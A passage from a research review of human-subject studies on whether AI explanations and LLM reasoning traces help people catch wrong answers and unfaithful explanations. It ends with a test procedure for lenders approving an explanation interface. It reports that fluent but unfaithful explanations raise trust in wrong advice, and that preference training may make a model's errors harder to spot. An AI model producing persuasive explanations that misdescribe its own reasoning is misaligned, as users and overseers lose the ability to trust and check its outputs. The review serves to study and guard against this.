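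| How the steps were ranked | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | about 0.02 |
| By the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.021 |
| By the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.065 |
| By models trained on the measured values, for responses with a correct answer | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| By models trained on the measured values, for responses with a wrong answer | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 |

The best untrained judge scored about three times as high as a random ranking but reached only a ninth of the ceiling. Training on thousands of measured steps helped mainly when the response ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues suggest that these cases may be easy because the model often makes up a wrong answer in its last step, so a judge can often be right just by flagging that step. The steps that mattered in correct solutions, where the model works out how to solve the problem, remained very hard to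 find.

The wording of a step therefore seems to give limited information about its importance, at least to a language model. People may do better or worse. A direct test could show them pairs of similar steps, like the two self-checks in the geometry problem, and ask which one made the final answer more likely. Guessing would score 50%, and splitting the continuations in half would again give a ceiling. Some participants could also see how often the model reached its answer from each point. If only those participants did well, the difficulty would come from the text revealing too little, rather than from the question.

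### Text that people like and text that trains models

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the reasoning text people find clearest is close to the least useful for training smaller models. They trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events in a passage, training each separately on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, summaries of it, explanations of it written afterwards, and correct reasoning that an algorithm had assembled by extracting the relevant facts. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's correct reasoning was among the worst.

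The researchers then recruited 100 people (125 according to the paper's introduction), 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Summaries | Later explanations | Algorithm's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
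| It is consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages. The median of 25 ratings from 1 to 5 would be a whole number, or a multiple of 0.2 if each person's five ratings were averaged first.

People clearly preferred the shorter, tidier texts. The summaries covered the same reasoning as the originals in under 100 words and scored about a point higher, so much of the difference may come from length and repetition. Longer text may also give a model more to learn from. The experiment compared only four kinds of text, so it can't separate these effects from a conflict between what suits people and what suits models.

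Bhambri and colleagues group the statements about gaps and consistency under "faithfulness", but both concern whether the reasoning is complete and fits the passage, not whether it produced the model's answer. Participants also rated whether the reasoning helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, which is closer to a question about the model. The algorithm's text scored 4.86 on this, the highest rating of any text on any statement, although no language model had written it. Participants had read instructions describing the text as an account of how the model arrived at its answer, and they could not check this from anything on the screen.

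## How explanations change reliance on wrong answers

Many experiments measure whether explanations help people catch wrong answers, but most do not test whether the explanations are true of the model. People can reject a wrong answer without noticing that its explanation is unfaithful, or accept it after reading a faithful explanation. The results still matter for faithfulness because an explanation's content affects whether people can see an error. For example, users can see why "wolf" is a bad answer if the husky classifier's explanation highlights the snow, but the same answer looks well founded if the explanation highlights the animal's muzzle. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses this risk as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create unwarranted trust.

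Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI will lead them to accept more wrong answers and more right ones, so a study has to report both rates.

### More acceptance or better judgment?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning text, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model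 wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 answered.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates. They show how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones (d′) and how far they leaned towards accepting or rejecting answers overall (the criterion, c). A more negative c means a stronger leaning towards accepting.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
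|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures for reasoning text don't support this. Compared with the answer alone, reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so its d′ (a measure of how well people tell the two apart) is about as high as that of the two-sided arguments. The one-sided explanations fit the conclusion a little better because they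 raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points.

The paper also claims that reasoning text and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Yet that share was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the four kinds of explanation. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they accepted wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference would have to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest was 11.

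Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote afterwards, but to only 56.5% of the reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. When participants found a reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not. The published figures imply that about 55% of the answers whose reasoning texts they found helpful were right, compared with 44% of the rest. Participants therefore relied on helpfulness more than its weak link to correctness justified.

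As Palod and colleagues report, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw a language model's responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

Whether persuasion helps or harms overall depends on how often the AI is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, whose AI was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Because right advice was 2.7 times as common as wrong advice, overall accuracy would fall only if the loss on wrong advice exceeded about 17 points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement even if explanations just made students more likely to follow the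 AI's advice, right or wrong.

Explanations can also make people follow AI advice more often without improving their decisions. The iStart trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. When the researchers added a written explanation, evaluators followed the advice more often and challenged wrong advice less often, but their decisions were no better.

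### Good explanations of wrong advice

A wrong diagnosis can come with a largely accurate explanation. For example, a model may correctly describe a shadow in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied such cases with 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

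Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. These ratings measure how accurately an explanation describes the X-ray, not how faithfully it describes the model. The researchers split the explanations at the median into higher- and lower-rated groups, then named the four combinations of these groups with right and wrong advice.

| Advice | Explanation | Name | Example from the study |
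|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | The AI suggests a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helps clinicians see the error |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | The AI suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation leads clinicians to agree |
| Right | Poor | Confusing | The AI recognises that the patient has inhaled foreign material, but clinicians do worse than without the explanation |
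| Right | Good | Convincing | The AI recognises pneumonia, and clinicians are usually right, especially with text |

Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, because gains in some situations cancelled losses in others. When the advice was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a saliency map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. If the written explanation was one of the better ones, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

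The same readiness to agree helped when the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, people who saw written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people who saw maps. Written explanations seem to have made participants agree with the AI more often in general, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

Text and saliency maps together worked best when right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In these cases, the combination improved accuracy over no explanation by 4.3 points in one passage of the paper and 6.3 in another. When the quality of the explanation did not match the advice, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The main analysis does not correct for the number of comparisons, so the individual figures deserve some caution.

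A hospital can't display only the matching explanations, because it would need to know beforehand whether the advice was right. It could instead look for a system whose explanations tend to be visibly bad when its advice is bad. For the written explanations in this study, the model chose a finding and then wrote a text to go with it, in the style of the radiology reports it had learned from. Such text may support the finding even when the image doesn't, although the researchers did not test how much this contributed to overreliance.

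Participants still preferred the text. They gave it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, compared with 3.11 for saliency maps. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier.

A preference for less useful explanations also appears in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024). The 136 participants answered questions about short passages with help from an AI that was right half the time. Depending on their group, they saw highlights chosen by people, highlights from integrated gradients or another automatic method, written explanations, or no explanation. Participants who saw highlights from integrated gradients gave them the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust but scored highest, although the differences in score between groups were not significant. But across all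 participants, those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations did worse.

That correlation depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right half the time will score 50%, so anyone who doubts it enough to reread the passage can do better. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the most trusting participants might have scored highest. Participants also found explanations of right answers more helpful than explanations of wrong ones. In the hate speech experiment, by contrast, trust barely fell after wrong classifications, perhaps because participants had no passage containing the correct answer.

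Incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is right, and a study that measures only overreliance will not detect this harm. In an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations of correct advice led participants to infer flawed strategies for the task. They performed worse while working with the AI, and the flawed strategies continued to impair their performance afterwards. Suppose a trainee has to learn the lender's policy, and the system correctly approves applicant A but gives "high income" as the reason. The trainee follows the advice and gets A's case right, but later approves a loan that the lender would refuse, to applicant B, who has a high income and a bad postcode.

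### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

People respond to errors in an AI's stated reasons, at least when checking facts. In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people correct or incorrect reasoning alongside an AI's answers. Correct reasoning increased their trust, their confidence and how often they took the AI's advice. But so did expressions of certainty, which a developer can add to any answer, right or wrong. Expressions of uncertainty reduced all three. Whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, although 68 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

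The format of the reasoning may affect how easily people find an error. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats, using only problems it solved correctly in all six. They then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty participants each judged one problem in all six formats and picked the step that contained the error, if they thought there was one.

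| Format | False alarms in correct solutions | Planted errors located | Chosen as overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Steps from the majority of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

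Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. People located errors better in plain steps than in plans and templates, and the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. The evidence for the rest of the conclusion is weaker. The false alarm rates correspond to about 2 in 26 answers for plain steps and 5 in 24 for smaller problems, a difference of three answers. Thirteen people liked the plan best, and 11 liked plain steps best.

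Participants' more specific opinions were also quite accurate. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, most of those who chose one picked smaller problems (13 people) or plain steps (10), the two formats in which people located the most errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because for questions that required combining facts from several texts, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats.

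Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones because a single altered step conflicts with the correct text around it. These solutions also averaged about four steps, far fewer than a typical reasoning text.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether justifications help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Because overall accuracy can reward readers for accepting everything, they sort the answers by whether they are right and by whether readers judge them correctly without a justification:

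balanced verifiability = (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄) / 4

Each V is the share of one group that readers judge correctly once they have the justification:

- V₁: wrong answers that they accepted without it
- V₂: wrong answers that they rejected without it
- V₃: right answers that they rejected without it
- V₄: right answers that they accepted without it

Someone who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5. A justification that always leads to the correct judgment scores 1.

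Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. The students could often work out the answer themselves, so a justification could add little.

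Language models acting as judges improved much more, from 55.0% without justifications to 84.8% with them. But the low starting point was largely due to how the researchers selected the problems: they chose equal numbers that models had judged correctly and incorrectly when answering quickly. When the same models had room to reason, they reached 85.0% without any justification, so reading a justification helped them about as much as working on the problem did.

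Training a model on the answers people prefer may make its errors harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training on school maths problems, again with language models as judges. After the model had learned from example answers, its justifications led the judges to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers they had missed without a justification. After further training on which answers people prefer, the figure fell to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing had removed signs of error. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability, so a better model may make fewer errors but leave those that remain harder to spot.

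### How well people think they did

Explanations can also give users a false impression of their own performance. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people each worked on ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on only five. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning, and a third read the full reasoning text before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

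The researchers had predicted that people would perform better if they saw the AI's reasoning, either in full or as a summary. Summaries did not change performance, but they raised people's trust and made the system more enjoyable to use. People who saw the full reasoning did worse than those who saw only answers. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and the group that saw the full reasoning overestimated most.

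The result for summaries is more reliable than the result for full reasoning text, because GPT-5 produced the answers for both the summary group and the answer-only group. The full reasoning text came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, since GPT-5 provides only summaries. Fernandes and colleagues selected problems on which the two models performed equally well, but the full-text group also had to press a button to see the answer. That group's drop in performance could therefore come from the length of the text, the way gpt-oss-20b writes, or the extra step.

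A further analysis linked the overestimation to how pleasant people found the system, not to how much they trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues think easy-to-read text may make people feel they have reasoned well. The overestimation could also make the system seem more pleasant, since people who believe they are doing well probably enjoy a task more.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an AI says 6,497 is not a prime number. Checking this by hand could take a long time, but if the AI explains that 73 × 89 = 6,497, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer in seconds. An explanation that the AI examined the number's properties and became confident it has factors would not help the reader check the answer. Even the multiplication doesn't show how the model found the answer.

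Lim and colleagues cite two papers that bear on this. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people verify only when the effort is low enough. A rough rule for a user who wants to minimise costs is to check an answer when

chance it is wrong × chance the check reveals this × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

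If an AI that reviews invoices is wrong on 5% of them, a check reveals 80% of the errors and each error costs $50, a check saves $2 on average. For someone paid $30 an hour, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than four minutes. An explanation that points to the relevant line of the contract might cut a ten-minute check to one minute and make it worth doing. Without that help, accepting the answer is a sensible decision, even though a researcher would record some of these acceptances as overreliance. (The rule leaves out the risk of wrongly rejecting a right answer, which makes checking less attractive.)

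Participants in the entrance exam study earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, but most could not have solved the problem themselves however much they were paid. When they said they did not know how to solve it, they judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 51.2% to 58.9% of the time with some form of explanation. When they said they already knew the answer, they judged correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and did no better with any of the four kinds. These subgroups are small, but like the maths results of Zhu and colleagues, they suggest that a justification helps most when readers can't easily judge the answer without it.

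Some of the best evidence that the type of task matters comes from Cohen, Feng and Bloch, who ran three experiments using grids with a missing shape and logic problems from the LSAT. The first version of their paper reported a "persuasion paradox". For the grids, a language model's explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction. The explanations also left people less able to recover when the AI was wrong, though this finding needs confirmation. For the logic problems, the model's explanations produced the highest accuracy and the best recovery, ahead of explanations written by experts and displays of the model's probabilities.

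The contrast could arise because some explanations are harder to check than others. A reader can compare an explanation of a logic problem with the premises line by line, because both are in words. To check an explanation of a grid, the reader has to translate a description back into shapes. But language models may also be better at logic problems in words than at visual puzzles, so their explanations of the logic problems may have been right more often. Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning summaries on very similar logic problems, so being able to compare the two texts is evidently not enough. A summary of how a model proceeded may omit the inference the reader needs to check.

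Sources and contradictions are easier to check. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues obtained a similar result with language models as judges. Rewriting a justification after comparing the solution with the model's other attempts helped the judges catch errors, because the new version showed where the attempts disagreed. Rewriting it in a different style did not help. For factual questions, adding the results of an outside fact check also helped.

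Explanations can make people more accurate even if people don't check them. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that asked them to evaluate trust, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations increased their accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. If the explanations revealed the model's verdict and the model was usually right, volunteers could have become more accurate by copying the verdict. Separate results for the questions that the model got wrong would show whether they did.

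Even an easy check helps only if it is relevant to whether the answer is right. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer review real transactions, 500 for each type of display. The analysts could see the full customer and payment details. Some displays added only the model's fraud score. Others also listed six features that had supposedly raised or lowered the score. These features were chosen by an explanation method, at random, or for being irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

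The analysts' mistakes would have cost the retailer 8.9% of possible revenue with the score alone, 9.7% to 11.6% with the three real explanation methods, 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones. The researchers found no evidence that the real explanations helped. Analysts took 51 seconds per transaction with the score alone and 58 to 67 seconds with the real explanations. They saw all the displays with explanations after the others, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession.

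Analysts could easily confirm the features listed in an explanation, but this did not settle whether the transaction was fraudulent. If a display listed an unusual delivery address, for example, the analyst could see that the address was unusual, but honest customers also send gifts to unusual addresses.

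## Deciding what an explanation interface may ask of its users

Someone who approves an explanation interface also decides what its users will have to notice for themselves. If a lender shows its loan officers a reason for each refusal and expects them to object when the reason is false, they must be able to tell. An approver can find out before release in five steps:

1. Write down what each explanation claims about the model.
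2. Test the claim by changing the model's input.
3. Mix known unfaithful explanations with real ones and count how many of each kind users flag.
4. Compare users' decisions with those of people who see no explanation and people who see only a confidence figure.
5. Decide what to show and what to tell users about its limits.

### Stating the claim and testing it

In the loan example, a reason such as "low income" can explain either the score or the decision. The lender should therefore use a statement that can be tested, such as "We would have approved this application if the income had been high." This is false for applicant D, who has a bad postcode and a low income, because the application is still rejected when it is rerun with a high income.

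*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its output. The tester should therefore run each prompt several times and include some edits that ought to make no difference. If the answer changes in 5% of runs after these harmless edits and in 6% after an edit to the factor the explanation cites, the test gives little evidence that the factor mattered.

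### Seeding unfaithful explanations

For the seeded test, the lender uses closed applications, so no live decision depends on the result. It picks cases in which rerunning the model shows that the postcode decided the outcome, and writes letters that give income as the reason, in the same style as the faithful letters. Officers review a mix of false and faithful letters with the screen, tools and instructions they would have after release, and flag any explanation they think misdescribes the model. They need a separate button for disagreeing with the decision, or the flags will mix objections to the decision with objections to the explanation.

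Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, ran a test on this pattern with wrong steps instead of unfaithful reasons. Their 125 participants each reviewed ten solutions to school maths problems, said whether each was correct, and located any wrong step. The solutions came from a set with nine kinds of planted error, such as a missing step or the wrong operator. People who read plain text detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. Those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds.

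A lender shouldn't expect rates like these, because readers can find a wrong step in a calculation by checking the page, but they can't tell that way whether the stated reason for refusing a loan is false. The set also contained 450 faulty solutions and only 50 correct ones, so it was better suited to measuring how many errors people catch than how often they mistake correct solutions for faulty ones. A test of an explanation interface needs plenty of faithful explanations to measure both.

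Suppose the lender's officers review 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are unfaithful. They flag 25% of the unfaithful ones and 20% of the faithful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Faithful | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 210 flags (24%) are right. Random flagging would have caught about 42 unfaithful explanations (20%), so the officers found about eight more than chance. They missed the other 150. An explanation that nobody flagged is hardly safer than one picked at random, since 19% of the unflagged explanations are unfaithful. If a specialist spends ten minutes on each flag, the lender pays for 42 minutes of work per unfaithful explanation found, compared with 50 minutes for checking explanations at random.

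The officers flag explanations at the same rates as Ana in the earlier example, 25% and 20%, so their d′ is 0.17. Even that small ability is uncertain. If each explanation had one reader and the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates would run from about −2 to 12 percentage points.

### What a useful detector would need

The share of flags that are right depends on how many explanations are unfaithful in the first place:

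share of flags that are right = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of explanations that are unfaithful, h is the share of unfaithful explanations that users flag, and f is the share of faithful ones they flag. If p is 0.2, h must be four times f for half of the flags to be right, but the officers' h is only 1.25 times their f.

The ratio isn't enough by itself, because someone who flags almost nothing can achieve it. The table applies four pairs of flag rates to the same 1,000 explanations.

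| Unfaithful ones flagged | Faithful ones flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Unfaithful ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the officers) | 20% | 210 | 24% | 150 |
| 4% | 1% | 16 | 50% | 192 |
| 80% | 20% | 320 | 50% | 40 |
| 80% | 5% | 200 | 80% | 40 |

The third row is a reasonable minimum for a lender that intends to rely on its officers. It requires a d′ of about 1.7, ten times the officers' current level. Pooling their opinions would not make up the difference in practice. Even if their errors were independent, the lender would have to average the impressions of about 100 officers per explanation, and errors are not independent when readers find the same false explanation convincing.

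The rarer unfaithful explanations are, the more accurately users must detect them for the same share of their flags to be right. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, only about 7% of the explanations from frontier models misled every observer. This shows how low the share of unfaithful explanations might be, though it isn't the full rate. If 7% of the lender's explanations were unfaithful and the officers flagged at the same rates, 9% of their flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, h would have to be 13 times f.

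The lender should set its minimum before the test and require the whole confidence interval, not just the average, to be above it. If the minimum is catching 80% of unfaithful explanations, officers would need to catch about 88 of 100 planted in the test, and more if the same few officers make all the judgments.

### Comparing with no explanation and a confidence figure

An explanation should also lead to better decisions than a simpler display does. In the LSAT experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which appears to be the one by Cohen, Feng and Bloch described earlier, the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%, and those who read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%.

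The probabilities seem to have made people less willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement with its correct answers fell from 62.5% to 55.0%, while the share of its wrong answers that people corrected rose from 27.5% to 35.0%. The explanations clearly helped in this task, although even with them people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. In the fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, by contrast, analysts did no better with explanations than with only a score. An approver therefore needs results for the specific task.

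Passing this comparison doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, since a lucid argument can help people however the model reached its answer.

### Letting users edit the input and rerun the model

If officers do badly in the seeded test, the lender may be able to give them better evidence. Rerunning the model looks the most promising in principle, because changing applicant D's details to match applicant B's can show that the letter is false.

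The controlled evidence is discouraging, but it concerns a different task. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend, using two datasets, and guess people's professions from short biographies. Some participants could change the input and see how the AI's prediction changed. They were no more accurate than people with fixed explanations and no less likely to follow wrong predictions, but more of them found the assistance useful in both reoffending tasks.

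They also named different factors as important to their own predictions. They mentioned race and sex more often than other participants in one dataset, and age and type of offence more often in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases. People who choose their own edits may try the factors they already suspect and miss others. For example, a loan officer might not think to change the postcode.

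Nobody in that experiment had to decide whether an explanation was true of the model, and no controlled trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether editing helps people do so. A designer could make the test easier by offering the one edit the explanation implies, such as a button to rerun the case with a high income. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), which collected users' comments on interactive explanations of image models, recommends allowing one edit at a time so that users can see the effect of each change. For a language model, the button should run the prompt several times and show how often the answer changed.

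### Showing contrasts

Another remedy is to show a contrasting case from the start. An officer who sees that applicant B was refused despite a high income has reason to doubt the letter to D without editing anything. The designer has to choose the case carefully, since many contrasting cases would also fit the false explanation.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of another kind of contrastive explanation, in which 628 people chose exercises for others. These explanations covered only the differences between the AI's choice and the one a person would probably have made, while ordinary explanations listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. After seeing contrastive explanations, people made better decisions on their own than those who had seen ordinary ones, and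 their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

This shows that a contrast can teach people about the task. It may not make the explanation more faithful, and may even make it less so, because a language model wrote up the differences and added its own common-sense knowledge. Some of what participants read may therefore not have influenced the AI's choice.

A designer could also show two competing explanations of the same output, one citing income and the other the postcode, and ask which is true of the model. No one seems to have tested this. The closest evidence is the exam study by Palod and colleagues, where arguments for and against an answer helped people judge whether it was right. With only the two explanations, the loan officer would choose the more plausible one, so the interface would also need to show a case for which they predict different outputs.

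### Displaying a faithfulness score

If the developer has already measured faithfulness, the interface could display the result. Of the experiments described here, only *Is Ignorance Bliss?* did so. Doctors in that study raised their ratings when a highlight was in the right place, even if its faithfulness score was close to zero. Their comments show that some deliberately ignored the score. One wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats" (F was the faithfulness score). A student who knew nothing about lungs reported using the score because they couldn't tell whether the highlight was correct.

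People who know the subject may therefore ignore a warning about an explanation when the explanation suits them. Withholding the explanations that fail the test is safer. Suppose the lender's software reruns every case before displaying the reason, and this check stops 90% of unfaithful explanations and 5% of faithful ones. Officers would then see 780 explanations, of which 20 are unfaithful. If they kept flagging at the same rates, only 5 of their 157 flags would be right, so the lender might do better to remove the flag button.

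For the faults that remain, a description may be more useful than a number. Matton and colleagues distinguish a faithfulness score for one question, a score for a whole dataset, and a pattern of unfaithfulness, which describes what the explanations leave out. In their nursing example, a low score would make an employer generally wary, whereas an employer who learned that the explanations never mention gender, although it affects the choice, would know not to use the model to compare men with women. The proposal is sensible but still needs testing with users.

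### Training users and telling them about limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on telling users about a model's limits. It reports a preregistered trial with 418 people in Britain. Each participant judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin images, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. One group saw no examples of the AI's output beforehand. Three other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slight blurring, rotation or brightness changes to an image could greatly alter the prediction.

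Ventura and colleagues then measured how closely people's ratings matched the AI's performance. Examples alone made almost no difference. Compared with the group that saw no examples, the warning about limits changed how closely trust matched performance on only three of the six measures of performance. Which 15 images a person happened to see had more effect than anything they had been told.

The researchers found no sign that people's trust became more accurate with experience, but this is weak evidence against training. Participants didn't know the correct diagnoses, so they couldn't learn from the AI's mistakes. The researchers also couldn't fit a reliable model of how accuracy changed over the 15 images.

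A seeded test could also serve as training if officers learned after each case which explanations were false and what had exposed them. The lender should then measure how well officers distinguish false explanations from faithful ones in new cases, because training may only make them flag more explanations of both kinds. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable recommendation*, also recommend training, along with deliberate friction to slow users down. They based this advice on sessions with 24 clinicians, 16 of whom thought aloud while checking prescriptions and eight of whom sketched designs, but did not test it in an experiment.

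### Making users decide first

An interface can hold back the AI's advice until users have made their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues report that this method reduced overreliance in earlier experiments, but that people disliked it. According to Zhu and colleagues, such interventions make people follow fewer wrong answers without improving their judgment of when to follow the AI, which is consistent with a shift in response bias.

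In the trial of exercise choices, one group decided first and then saw the contrastive explanation. Their accuracy and learning did not differ significantly from those of people who saw it straight away, but they felt less competent and less in control.

Deciding first could even make users worse at judging faithfulness. An officer who has just refused an application because of its low income will find "low income" a convincing explanation of the model's decision, although she knows only that it matches her own reason. A better use of the delay, which would need its own trial, would be to have her read the explanation, predict what the model will do when the income changes, and then see the result. If the explanation is false, she will see her prediction fail.

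### Reasons or arguments?

Many explanations will reach an approver without anyone having tested whether they are faithful to the model. One position is that an interface should never present untested explanations as reasons.

People act on the reasons they are given. An applicant who is wrongly told that a low income caused the refusal may spend a year raising it and be refused again. An employer who reads only about a nurse's skills and character has no reason to check whether gender influenced the recommendation, but might have checked if there had been no explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that a fluent but unfaithful explanation can mislead people more than having none. Readers can't be expected to catch the fault themselves if they perform like the loan officers. Developers should be responsible for testing explanations because, unlike applicants, they can rerun the model.

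The opposing position is that unverified explanations are still useful if the interface labels them as arguments. Readers then ask whether the argument holds, which they can often check. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives the example of a model that sets out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaves the decision to the doctor. Withholding such text has a downside, as the gap between 48.5% and 72.5% on the LSAT problems suggests. Unverified explanations can also help people predict a model's answers, as Hong and Roth found. And full verification is impossible, because testers can only try the changes they think of.

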